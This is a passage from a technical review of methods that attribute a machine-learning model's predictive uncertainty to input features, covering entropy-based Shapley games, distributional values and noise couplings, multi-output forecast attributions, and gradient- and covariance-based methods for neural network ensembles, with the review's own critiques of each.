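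Critics also complain that a Shapley value has no clear meaning, because a feature can matter and still receive little credit. Watson and colleagues respond by proving that a feature's contribution to a set is zero for every possible input exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome once the features in the set are known. The standard value function guarantees only that such an uninformative feature contributes zero, since a feature such as Z can contribute nothing to the mean and still be informative.

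This response is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers the Kullback-Leibler, information-gain and conditional-entropy games but not averaged entropy, which all the experiments use. Under averaged entropy, X contributes nothing in any case, although the outcome clearly depends on it. The theorem also applies only to contributions to one set at a time, and Watson and colleagues concede that averaging over many sets "muddies the waters somewhat".

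Even in the games that the theorem covers, contributions can cancel out for a single case. Suppose a feature raises the probability of an event from 0.4 to 0.6. This changes which outcome is more likely but leaves the entropy the same, so the feature contributes nothing to the entropy. Exact cancellation is rare, but Watson and colleagues acknowledge that near-cancellation may be common in finite data.

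The last objection is that exact Shapley values take too long to compute. For many common types of model the problem is #P-hard, even when the features are independent, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. With 40 features, the formula for each feature's attribution sums over more than 500 billion subsets of the other features.

Sampling helps because the Shapley formula gives more weight to individual sets that are very small or very large. According to Watson and colleagues, just over 0.1% of the sets carry half of the total weight in this example. But reaching 90% of the weight takes more than half of the sets.

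The choice of value function greatly affects how much computation is needed, as the fast algorithm of Mohammadi and colleagues for additive Gaussian processes showed. Averaged entropy needs one trained model, which is run many times, much as when explaining a prediction. The interval-width method needs a newly trained model for each set of features, so a dataset with 12 features requires 4,096 models. Il Idrissi and colleagues reduce this number by sampling the orders in which features join. With 16 features and 1,000 sampled orders, this was about ten times as fast as the exact calculation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) raises a similar objection to value functions based on squared error, and adds that estimating a value for every sampled set makes it hard to determine how precise the final attributions are.

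## Explaining a whole distribution instead of one number

All the value functions in the previous section turn a prediction into a single number before any feature gets credit. In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) object to this step because it discards part of what users want to know. Suppose an image classifier for cats, dogs and foxes labels a fox as a cat, and the user wants to know why it chose "cat" rather than "fox". Standard software explains the probability of each class separately, as if there were three unrelated models. Its scores can show that the ears raised the probability of "cat", but not which class that probability came from. Entropy does not help either, because probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same entropy whichever class gets the 0.8.

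### Distributional values

Franceschi and colleagues keep the prediction random throughout the calculation. They start with a set S of known features and replace the others with reference values, such as black pixels. The payoff of S is then a random outcome from the model's predictive distribution, rather than a probability. They write this payoff as a fixed function of the input and random noise ε. For a yes/no outcome where "yes" has probability π(S), ε is uniform between 0 and 1, and the payoff is 1 if ε ≤ π(S) and 0 otherwise.

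The next step is to add feature j and compute the payoff again with the same noise. The feature's marginal contribution is the change:

v(S ∪ {j}, ε) − v(S, ε)

Sharing the noise ensures that a useless feature contributes nothing. If the outcome had a probability of 0.5 both with and without the feature, two separate draws would still differ half the time.

The last step is to draw the set S at random, using the Shapley weights. The distributional value of feature j is the resulting random change, so the attribution has a distribution, whose mean is the ordinary Shapley value. Franceschi and colleagues measure a feature's overall importance by the probability that the change is not zero.

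For a yes/no outcome, the change can only be +1, 0 or −1:

P(+1) = average over S of max(π(S ∪ {j}) − π(S), 0)

P(−1) = average over S of max(π(S) − π(S ∪ {j}), 0)

In the first section's example, age raised a patient's risk by 0.08 or 0.13, depending on the order in which the features were added. Its distributional value is therefore +1 with probability 0.105 and never −1, which gives no more information than the ordinary Shapley value of 0.105. The method gives new information only when adding a feature raises the probability for some sets of other features and lowers it for others.

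A normally distributed payoff has the form μ(S) + σ(S)ε, where ε is standard normal. The contribution of feature j to one set is then also normal:

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ~ N( μ(S ∪ {j}) − μ(S), [σ(S ∪ {j}) − σ(S)]² )

The distributional value is a mixture of these normal distributions over all the sets. In the earlier example where X is the outcome's mean and Z its standard deviation, suppose the reference value of Z is 0.5. At z = 0.9, Z's distributional value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. Z therefore gets some credit, whereas an explanation of the mean gives it none. But the result at z = 0.1 is the same, although Z now makes the prediction more certain. Franceschi and colleagues suggest adding a sign to show whether the spread rose or fell.

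With three or more classes, each class gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus its own random noise, and the class with the highest score is selected. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each class is selected with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Reusing the same noise after adding a feature gives a pair of selected classes, such as "fox" before and "cat" after. The distributional value is then a table of the probabilities of switching from each class to each other class. Franceschi and colleagues derive a formula for these probabilities, so there is no need to simulate the noise.

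### The XOR game

Ordinary Shapley values can be zero for features that matter a great deal. Suppose an outcome is certain to be 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. This rule is XOR, or "exclusive or".

| Known features | Outcome |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| first only | 1 |
| second only | 1 |
| both | 0 |

Each of the two features contributes +1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Its distributional value is +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2, so the feature changes the outcome with probability 1.

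The zeros are correct as shares of a total, because the outcome with both features is the same as with neither, but they are misleading as measures of whether the model uses the features. For yes/no outcomes, we can fix this without random payoffs. The probability of a change is the average absolute marginal contribution, which standard software could also report.

Franceschi and colleagues found a milder case of such cancellation in a model that predicts whether people have a high income. For one high earner whom the model misclassified, race had a Shapley value close to zero, but its distributional value had a clearly positive variance because race raised the prediction in some sets and lowered it in others. Across the whole test set, the model correctly identified 46.1% of Black high earners and 60.7% of white ones. Switching only the recorded race changed these figures to 53.8% and 57.3%.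 This comparison provides much stronger evidence than one person's variance that the model uses race.

### Case studies on images and text

Franceschi and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the features used by a simple classifier of iris flowers. One ranked them by the probability of a change, and the other by the usual heuristic, which adds up the sizes of a feature's Shapley values for all classes. The rankings differed for about 80% of the flowers, and in about a third of those cases the top feature was different. The choice of ranking therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show which one is better.

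In a photo of a cat, the ears and tail moved the prediction from "fox squirrel" to "Egyptian cat", while parts of the face moved it from a breed of terrier to "Egyptian cat". The method also suggested reasons for mistakes. For example, a network labelled a sweet shop as a shoe shop, apparently because it mistook bottles in the background for shoes.

To test these maps, Franceschi and colleagues blacked out parts of two images, starting with the parts most responsible for moving the prediction from one class to another. The prediction generally moved back faster than when they chose the parts using either class's Shapley values alone. But they didn't compare their method with the difference between the two classes' Shapley values, which is the obvious standard alternative.

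They also tested two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on sentences that differed only in whether the subject was "he" or "she". The table shows how changing "he" to "she" affected the next word.

| Sentence | Model | Probability of any change | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| works as a … | GPT-2 | 0.80 | pilot to nurse (0.29) |
| works as a … | GPT-2 XL | 0.46 | lawyer to nurse (0.07) |
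| wanted to go to the … with friends | GPT-2 | 0.28 | game to school (0.10) |
| wanted to go to the … with friends | GPT-2 XL | 0.13 | bar to house (0.06) |

Researchers already knew that these models reproduce gender stereotypes. The switching probabilities add detail about which jobs replace which. These probabilities are relative to a list of roughly 100 possible continuations, some of them chosen by hand.

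### How the choice of noise changes the explanation

Distributional values can depend on how the noise represents the model's distributions, even when the representation is exact, contrary to what Franceschi and colleagues state. Suppose the payoff is standard normal both with and without a feature. If both payoffs equal e, where e is standard normal noise, they differ by 0. Because −e is also standard normal, it is equally exact to let one payoff equal e and the other −e. They then differ by 2e, which has a standard deviation of 2.

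The distribution of the difference between two random outcomes depends on how the outcomes pair up, which statisticians call a coupling, as well as on the distribution of each outcome. Their argument mistakenly leaves out the coupling. The difference between two normal outcomes has the same mean under every coupling, but its standard deviation can be anything from |σ₁ − σ₂| to σ₁ + σ₂. The formula above gives the smallest of these values.

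Couplings matter even more with several classes. Suppose adding the ears to a picture changes the probabilities of cat, dog and fox from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One way to pick a class is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, giving each class a segment whose length is its probability, then draw a uniform random number and choose the class whose segment contains it. The segments can be in any order.

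| Noise | Any change | Cat to fox | Cat to dog | Dog to fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in the order cat, dog, fox | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uniform, in the order dog, cat, fox | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

All three rows reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, with "cat" falling by 0.3 and "fox" rising by 0.3. But the probability that the ears change the label from "cat" to "fox" ranges from 0 to 0.30.

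Oberst and Sontag described this problem for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), five years before distributional values appeared. They proposed Gumbel noise because it meets the reasonable requirement that the outcome should change only to a class whose probability has risen relative to that of the original class. But all three rows of the table meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

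Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, recommend matching the noise to the type of outcome, with Gumbel noise for unordered classes and a single shared threshold for ordered ones, such as credit-risk tiers. In their experiments, the wrong coupling made counterfactual errors three to nine times as large, even when the model fitted the data equally well, and more data didn't help. Those experiments had a true mechanism to recover, but an ordinary classifier only returns probabilities, so there is no true answer to how often the ears would have changed the output from "cat" to "fox". If a program draws random outputs, its seed fixes a coupling, but an explanation that uses this coupling partly describes the sampling procedure rather than the model.

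The mean of a distributional value is the ordinary Shapley value under any coupling. The XOR result also holds under any coupling, because its outcomes are certain. For yes/no outcomes, the shared threshold gives the smallest possible probability of a change, which makes it a natural convention.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with more classes, no single noise scheme gives the smallest probability of a change for every pair of distributions. But it also proves that no coupling can keep the class the same more than twice as often as Gumbel noise does. In the first GPT-2 test, the next word stayed the same with probability 0.20 under Gumbel noise, so it can stay the same with probability at most 0.40 under any noise. Changing "he" to "she" therefore changes the word with probability at least 0.60. For GPT-2 XL, the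 same bound is too weak to show anything. The figure of 0.29 for "pilot" to "nurse" depends on the Gumbel noise.

### Models with a posterior

Franceschi and colleagues assume the model is a deterministic map from inputs to distributions, so the same input always produces the same predictive distribution. They leave Bayesian models to later work.

The coupling problem is smaller for epistemic uncertainty, because the posterior determines how the payoffs vary together, as in GP-SHAP. Chau and colleagues calculate the covariances between payoffs in that method, so Franceschi and colleagues are wrong to describe it as assuming independent payoffs. A Bayesian version of distributional values would still need a convention for the noise in the outcome.

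One result from Franceschi and colleagues could be a starting point. If a model is chosen at random from several, the distributional value is a mixture of the values for each model. Suppose a feature raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in one member of a two-model ensemble and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 in the other. The mixture gives a 0.2 probability of a change, but the averaged prediction is 0.5 with or without the feature, so it doesn't show that the models disagree.

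### Several outputs at once

Couplings also matter when a model predicts several quantities, such as electricity demand for each hour of tomorrow. Here the coupling can be part of the prediction, because a good model learns that a high value at noon makes a high value at 1 p.m. more likely. Koenen and colleagues explain the uncertainty of such forecasts with three games, all based on the averaged entropy described in the previous section. For outputs Y₁ to Y_T and an input x, they use the following entropies:

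| Game | Entropy | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(Y_t given x) | What makes this hour uncertain by itself? |
| Sequential | H(Y_t given Y₁, …, Y_{t−1} and x) | What makes this hour uncertain once the earlier hours are known? |
| Joint | H(Y₁, …, Y_T given x) | What makes the whole day uncertain? |

The joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, by the chain rule. Shapley values add up in the same way, so a feature's joint attribution is the sum of its sequential attributions. The feature's effect on the dependence between outputs is the sum of its marginal attributions minus its joint attribution, which Koenen and colleagues call the cross-component term.

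Suppose demand at noon and at 1 p.m. each has a normal distribution with variance 1. A single feature sets their correlation, which is 0.8 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. A correlation of 0.8 lowers the joint entropy by 0.51 nats, compared with an average reduction of 0.26. In a case with the higher correlation, the feature receives these attributions:

| Game | Noon | 1 p.m. | Whole forecast |
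|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | – |
| Sequential | 0 | −0.26 | – |
| Joint | – | – | −0.26 |
| Cross-component | – | – | +0.26 |

A method that explains each hour separately would give this feature zero, even though it affects the forecast. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any method that divides a list of outputs among the features and keeps the usual Shapley properties. Koenen and colleagues keep those properties but add a payoff that depends on all the outputs together.

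The joint game can still mislead someone who cares about the two hours' total demand. The higher correlation lowers the joint entropy but raises the variance of the total from 2 to 3.6. A grid operator who took the −0.26 to mean less uncertainty about the total might keep too little power in reserve. The cross-component term doesn't solve this problem, because a strong negative correlation would also make that term positive while lowering the variance of the total.

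### Tests on three forecasting models

Koenen and colleagues first used simulated data in which they controlled each feature's role. A feature that affected only the mean received zero attribution in every game. One that affected only the correlations between outputs received zero in the marginal game but the largest negative attribution in the sequential game.

They then trained NGBoost, a method based on decision trees, to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. The model predicts a mean for each block and a full covariance matrix, so they could calculate the entropies exactly. On one workday, low humidity at 6 a.m. made the forecasts for nearly every daytime block more certain. Humidity's sequential attributions were smaller because the earlier blocks already carried part of the same information. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the joint uncertainty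 but made the blocks depend more strongly on each other. Over the whole test set, whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but not the joint uncertainty, and the reverse was true of the morning temperature and humidity.

The last test compared two models that forecast a day's electricity use by simulating possible days. Koenen and colleagues trained one of them, a neural network called DeepAR, on the electricity data. The other was Chronos, the pretrained model mentioned earlier, which had not been trained on that data. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 0.127 for DeepAR and 0.130 for Chronos, but cross-component terms made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos.

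The attributions explain only differences from the average case, so Koenen and colleagues go too far in interpreting this share as a measure of how much joint structure a model has learned. If a model learned strong dependence between hours but that dependence never changed with the input, its share would be zero. The size of the share for Chronos is also uncertain, because the two methods they used to estimate the entropies differed substantially for Chronos, though they agreed closely for DeepAR. One method assumes a Gaussian pattern of dependence, and the other uses distances between simulated days.

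Many forecasting models learn no dependence between time steps, so there is none to explain. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, note that recent pretrained models often predict each time step separately. Users who want whole trajectories must add the dependence themselves. *PathFM* (2026) shows two ways to do this for Chronos-2, a newer model: treating the steps as independent, or making them all high or all low together. Koenen and colleagues warn that their method is uninformative in such cases, because any dependence comes from the added procedure.

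### Information gained and effort required

Both methods give readers much more to interpret. With ten digits, an ordinary explanation gives each pixel ten scores, while the distributional value gives it 90 switching probabilities and a probability of no change. For a forecast with eight outputs, the three games and the cross-component term give each feature 18 numbers instead of eight. Both methods also take more computation. Even after combining 87 inputs into six groups, Koenen and colleagues had to simulate at least 64,000 days to explain one electricity forecast.

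There is little evidence that people can use this much detail. Franceschi and colleagues say that distributional values are for knowledgeable users and are not ready for the general public. Neither they nor Koenen and colleagues tested their explanations on users, and in other studies people had trouble with simpler displays. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts with ordinary 95% prediction intervals. The participants often misinterpreted the intervals and felt less confident in their decisions. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how features interact, and even though the participants had a lot of experience in machine learning, all of them found the display of interactions difficult. One mistook the uncertainty shown for the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

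Explaining a few quantiles is often a better compromise for numeric outcomes. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) gives separate explanations for the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles of predicted demand. *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models* (2025) builds the explanation into a model of electricity prices, which produces a curve showing each input's effect on each predicted quantile. Quantiles don't require a coupling, and they show whether the spread widens or narrows. In the X and Z example, moving Z from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the 95th percentile by 0.66 and lowers the 5th by the same amount, while moving it to 0.1 does the opposite.

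Quantiles do not work for unordered classes, and separate quantiles for each hour don't capture the dependence between hours. If a planner cares about the day's total demand or its peak, it is simpler to calculate that quantity from the simulated days and explain its quantiles. The joint game is more useful to a developer who doesn't yet know which aspect of the dependence matters. Switching probabilities are most useful for investigating a particular confusion between two classes, as long as the developer checks whether the answer holds under a different choice of noise.

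## Tracing a neural network's uncertainty to its inputs

Shapley values take too long to compute for an image with thousands of pixels. For neural networks, researchers have therefore used gradients and gradient-based explanations to attribute entropy, noise in the data and disagreement within an ensemble to the features of a single input.

### The gradient of the uncertainty

The earliest of these methods is sensitivity analysis, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) extended to uncertainty in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their network has an extra random input that stands for influences missing from the data. Varying the weights gives the epistemic uncertainty, and varying the extra input while the weights stay fixed gives the aleatoric uncertainty. The sensitivity to feature i is

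I(i) = average over test cases of | ∂σ / ∂xᵢ |

where σ is the standard deviation that comes from one of these two sources. They drew 200 sets of weights and 200 values of the extra input for each set, so every test case took 40,000 runs of the network.

They first tried the method on 500 simulated cases with the outcome 7 sin(x₁) + 3|cos(x₂/2)|ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The noise level depends only on x₂, and high values of x₁ are rare. As expected, the aleatoric uncertainty was sensitive to x₂ and the epistemic uncertainty to x₁. They then analysed eight public datasets, for which nobody knows the right answer. In power plant data, for example, the aleatoric uncertainty was most sensitive to temperature and air pressure.

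A dataset on ship engines shows why a gradient doesn't identify the source of the uncertainty. Two features, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, had the same value in every record. The epistemic uncertainty was very sensitive to both, because the training data contained no other values. This sensitivity is a useful warning to engineers that the predictions may fail if either one changes. But the two features can't explain why the uncertainty is higher for one record than another, since they are the same in every record.

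The opposite error is to miss an input that causes the uncertainty. Suppose a network was trained on data from patients aged up to 70, and its epistemic uncertainty rises with age beyond 70 but levels off at 90. For a 95-year-old patient, the gradient of the uncertainty with respect to age is zero, even though the patient's age is the reason for the uncertainty.

### Adding up gradients along a path

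Integrated Gradients, described earlier, avoids this problem, and the same calculation works for entropy:

a(i) = ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ) (dxᵢ/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to the entropy at the input minus the entropy at the baseline, a property called completeness. For the 95-year-old patient, a path that starts at age 60 would include the ages at which the uncertainty rose.

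In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) applied this to a network that tells dogs from cats. In one photo, a leash and a human hand raised the entropy. But they found that the simple version generally performed poorly, partly because of the usual black baseline. Suppose a two-class network's prediction is even odds for a black image, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and its prediction for a photo has an entropy of 0.60 nats. The attributions then sum to −0.09, so they explain why the network is slightly less uncertain about the photo than about the black image. The straight path between the two images also passes through faded images unlike anything in the training data, where the gradients are noisy.

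Perez and colleagues replace both the baseline and the path. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. To find a baseline, they search for a code whose image resembles the original and has the same predicted class, but has almost no predictive entropy. The attributions therefore sum to nearly all of the original's entropy. The path is a straight line between the baseline's code and the original's, which keeps the images along it realistic, and a short final step corrects any reconstruction errors.

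They tested the method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photos of celebrities. For the photos, the network had to detect a smile. They blurred the pixels with the highest attributions first, and the table shows the share of the entropy that the blurring had removed by the time an image had lost about 5% of its information.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy baseline, path between codes | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
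| Low-entropy baseline, straight path | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Plain baseline, straight path | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| CLUE | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The baseline accounts for all the improvement on the two simpler datasets, and the path through realistic images helps only with faces. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tuned the blur strength for each task and every method did worse with a stronger blur.

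Completeness doesn't determine which baseline is right. If a network gives 4 and 9 similar probabilities for a digit, with 4 slightly higher, this method compares the digit with a clear 4. The attributions then show what makes it a poor 4. A clear 9 would also have almost no entropy, but using it as the baseline would give a different explanation.

### UA-Backprop

Searching for a baseline takes time for every image, and autoencoders work poorly on complicated ones. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. Their method, UA-Backprop, divides the uncertainty among the network's outputs and passes the shares back to the pixels.

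The method first splits the uncertainty by class, which is possible because entropy is a sum with one term for each class. In the earlier ensemble whose two members gave 90/10 and 10/90, the disagreement was 0.368 nats, so each class receives 0.184. The method then divides each class's share among the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. For each logit, it takes a heatmap of the pixels that influence that logit, scales the heatmap to sum to one, and multiplies it by the logit's share. The sum of these maps is the uncertainty attribution. Wang and colleagues describe this as a single backward pass, although their formula requires a separate heatmap for every class in every member of the ensemble.

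The attributions sum to the total uncertainty and are never negative, as Wang and colleagues wanted, but neither property is evidence that the map is right. Even a random heatmap would give a complete attribution if it summed to one. The heatmaps in the last step show which pixels affect a class's score, and these may differ from the pixels that make the network unsure. Because no pixel can have a negative value, the map also can't show that part of an image made the network more certain.

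In tests with deep ensembles on four image datasets, where up to 2% or 5% of the pixels were blurred, UA-Backprop removed an average of 61% of the epistemic uncertainty. Blur IG (a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image) removed 58%, ordinary Integrated Gradients 56% and CLUE 39%. But UA-Backprop came first in only one of the eight combinations of dataset and limit. On a dataset of small colour photos with the 5% limit, for example, it removed 85% and Blur IG removed 97%.

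Wang and colleagues also used the maps to retrain networks on small samples of 500 to 4,000 images. Average accuracy was 48.8% without the maps, 51.4% with them, and 50.7% with Integrated Gradients. They suggest that the network learned to ignore misleading parts of the image. But each pixel's weight was M(1 − M), where M is its scaled attribution. This weight increases with M when M is below one half, and nearly every pixel must be below one half when the values sum to one. The retraining therefore emphasised the pixels with the highest uncertainty attributions, and it may have helped simply because those pixels tend to lie on the object.

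### A separate output for the variance

When the outcome is a number and the uncertainty comes from noise in the data, there is a simpler solution. Iversen and colleagues add a second output to the network, as mentioned earlier, and apply standard explanation methods to it. One output predicts the mean μ and the other the variance σ². Training minimises the sum over all cases of

ln σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

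The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance when the prediction is far off. If the squared error for a certain kind of case averages 4, the loss is lowest at a predicted variance of 4. Training both outputs from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the mean alone. This also lets a company add the variance output to a network it already uses.

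The researchers created data with 75 features, five of which determined the noise, and counted how many of those five each method ranked in its top five for a single case. With simple noise, Shapley values for the variance output found 85% of them, the method of Watson and colleagues found 59%, and CLUE found 7%, no better than guessing. CLUE also found 85% when the researchers averaged its attributions over the 200 most uncertain cases. It looks for changes that would reduce uncertainty, so it finds little when uncertainty is already low. The comparison with Watson and colleagues is less clear, because their method ran on a different type of model.

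Iversen and colleagues tested explanations of variance on images that each contained two handwritten digits. The white digit set the mean of the outcome and the grey digit set its standard deviation, so a good explanation of the variance should highlight the grey digit. For the same output, layer-wise relevance propagation placed 94% of the relevance on the grey digit, Shapley values 54% and Integrated Gradients only 38%, so the choice of explanation method mattered a great deal. The network had separate branches for the mean and the variance, which probably made the two easier to tell apart.

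In many real networks, the prediction and its uncertainty depend on the same inputs. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that outputs a correction to gyroscope readings and the logarithm of that correction's variance. The gyroscope's y-axis had the highest attributions for both the correction and its uncertainty, while data from the star tracker, a camera that measures orientation from the stars, hardly mattered for either.

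A variance output covers only aleatoric uncertainty. For the 95-year-old patient, it extrapolates from younger patients and may return a small variance, because the network was not trained to detect unfamiliar cases. The predicted variance can also be larger because the mean output misses a real pattern, even though the resulting errors are not noise.

### Ensemble disagreement and pairs of features

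Explaining epistemic uncertainty means explaining why the members of an ensemble disagree. Bley and colleagues start from the variance of the members' predictions y₁ to y_M:

s² = (1/M) Σ (yₘ − ȳ)² = (1/M) Σ yₘ² − ȳ²

Multiplying out ȳ² leaves only products of two predictions. Now suppose that each member has its own feature attributions and that they add up to its prediction. With two features, one member's prediction is a₁ + a₂ and another's is b₁ + b₂, and their product is

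(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each term on the right belongs to a pair of features, and a feature can pair with itself. Collecting the terms for each pair over the whole ensemble gives

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the attribution of feature i, which varies from member to member. The explanation is therefore the covariance matrix of the members' attributions. A researcher explains each member with an ordinary method and then computes the covariances, which takes little extra time. Bley and colleagues call the result CovLRP if the ordinary method is layer-wise relevance propagation. They call it CovGI if it is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.

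The matrix sums to s² only if each member's attributions sum to its prediction. Plain gradients don't, so their covariances measure how the members' slopes differ and have no fixed relation to s². Shapley values and Integrated Gradients sum to the prediction minus a baseline value. If the baseline value also differs between members, the matrix sums to the variance of that difference, not of the prediction. Gradient × Input and some forms of relevance propagation leave a similar gap when a network has biases (constants added inside its units), because part of the prediction then isn't attributed to any feature.

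For linear models, assigning each product to a pair of features follows directly from the algebra. For other networks, Bley and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the matrix's entries sum to the right total and that every entry for a feature ignored by all members is zero.

### The diagonal and marginal summaries

A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so its matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the matrix to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the variance of each feature's attribution. The marginal summary adds to that variance the attribution's covariances with all the others, which gives its covariance with the prediction, Cov(Rᵢ, y). In the earlier two-weight example, the variances of the attributions are the diagonal summary, and the shares of the prediction's variance are the marginal summary.

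Consider two hypothetical patients whose hospital stay an ensemble of two networks predicts from age and blood pressure.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (age + blood pressure) | 3 + 1 = 4 days | 3 + 3 = 6 days |
| Network 2 (age + blood pressure) | 1 + 3 = 4 days | 1 + 1 = 2 days |
| Variance of the prediction | 0 | 4 |
| Covariance of the two attributions | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonal summary (age, blood pressure) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
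| Marginal summary (age, blood pressure) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The diagonal summary is the same for both patients, although the networks' predictions are identical for patient A and differ by four days for patient B. A variance can't be negative, so the summary can't show that a feature lowers the uncertainty. Negative covariances can lower it, as they do for patient A, but the diagonal excludes them. Schiller and colleagues nevertheless define an uncertainty attribution as this diagonal.

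Networks often give the same answer based on different evidence, as they do for patient A. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify heart recordings and differed only in their random seeds. All were accurate, but their attribution maps for the same task had an average correlation of only 0.52. A diagonal heatmap could therefore be bright where the networks use different evidence, even if they give the same answer.

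The marginal summary has the right total and can be negative, but it also loses information. Patient A would get the same zeros if both networks ignored age and blood pressure, or if they agreed exactly about the effect of each.

### Tests of the covariance method

Bley and colleagues compared the methods on seven regression datasets, including house prices, bicycle rentals and wine quality. They took the 100 most uncertain test cases, replaced the features one at a time in order of their attributions, and tracked how quickly the variance fell. The table shows the average area under the variance curve, where lower is better.

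| Explanation of the variance | Ensemble of 10 networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
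| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal version of CovLRP had the best average, although Shapley values beat it on one dataset with the ensemble. The marginal version of CovGI was no better than plain Gradient × Input. This is because the gradient of s² is twice the covariance between the members' predictions and their gradients, so in a network without biases, Gradient × Input applied to s² is exactly twice the marginal summary and ranks the features in the same order. CovGI's advantage in this test therefore comes from dropping the covariances.

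This result is surprising because the method's main idea is that pairs of features matter. Bley and colleagues suggest that the covariances are reliable only near the original input, and replacing features moves the case away from it. If so, the result partly reflects the test and doesn't show that the diagonal describes the original prediction better.

### Repairing the training data

Bley and colleagues also tested whether explanations could reveal gaps in the training data. They trained ensembles of five networks to classify celebrity photos as male or female, leaving out all photos with eyeglasses from one ensemble's training data and all photos with hats from another's. When they continued training with the missing photos, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats.

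For each ensemble, the researchers chose the 100 test photos whose uncertainty fell the most and explained them with the diagonal version of CovLRP. The eyeglasses or hats were a main source of uncertainty before the extra training and contributed much less afterwards. The method thus found a gap that the researchers had created. It didn't guide the repair, because they already knew which photos to add, and they selected test photos in which the gap was likely to matter. In a harder test, someone who doesn't know what is missing would use the explanations to choose new photos, and the researchers would compare the gain with the gain from adding random photos.

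### Interactions between features

The covariances were more useful in a second case, on German electricity prices. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on data from 2019 and examined three days in February 2020, when a storm caused very high wind-power production. High renewable production and low demand each contributed to the uncertainty, and the matrix also showed a strong positive interaction between the two around midnight.

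This led the researchers to consider residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. When it is very low, operators of fossil-fuel plants may sell at a loss to avoid shutting down, so prices become erratic. Over the whole month, uncertainty was higher when residual demand was lower. A heatmap of single features would not have shown that demand and renewable production mattered in combination. Bley and colleagues treat the ensemble's disagreement as a forecast of volatile prices, but the networks may also have disagreed because they had seen few such storms.

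Summing the contributions of all the pairs that include a feature always discards this kind of detail, because many different sets of interactions can give the same sum. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the same step for a single model, where the sum equals the feature's ordinary attribution.

Even the full matrix doesn't completely separate the effects of single features from interactions. Suppose each network computes w·x₁·x₂ with its own weight w, both inputs equal 1, and w has a variance of 4. Neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values give each feature half of every prediction, so all four entries of the matrix equal 1. The diagonal therefore attributes half of the uncertainty to single features, even though all of it comes from the interaction, because Shapley values split each network's interaction between the two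 features before the covariances are computed.

Grouping features is a practical compromise. An analyst can add up each network's attributions within regions of an image, such as the eyes and the mouth, and then compute the covariances between regions. The resulting matrix has the same total as the full one but is small enough to read. Bley and colleagues similarly combined interactions in the electricity data over six-hour periods.

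### A medical application

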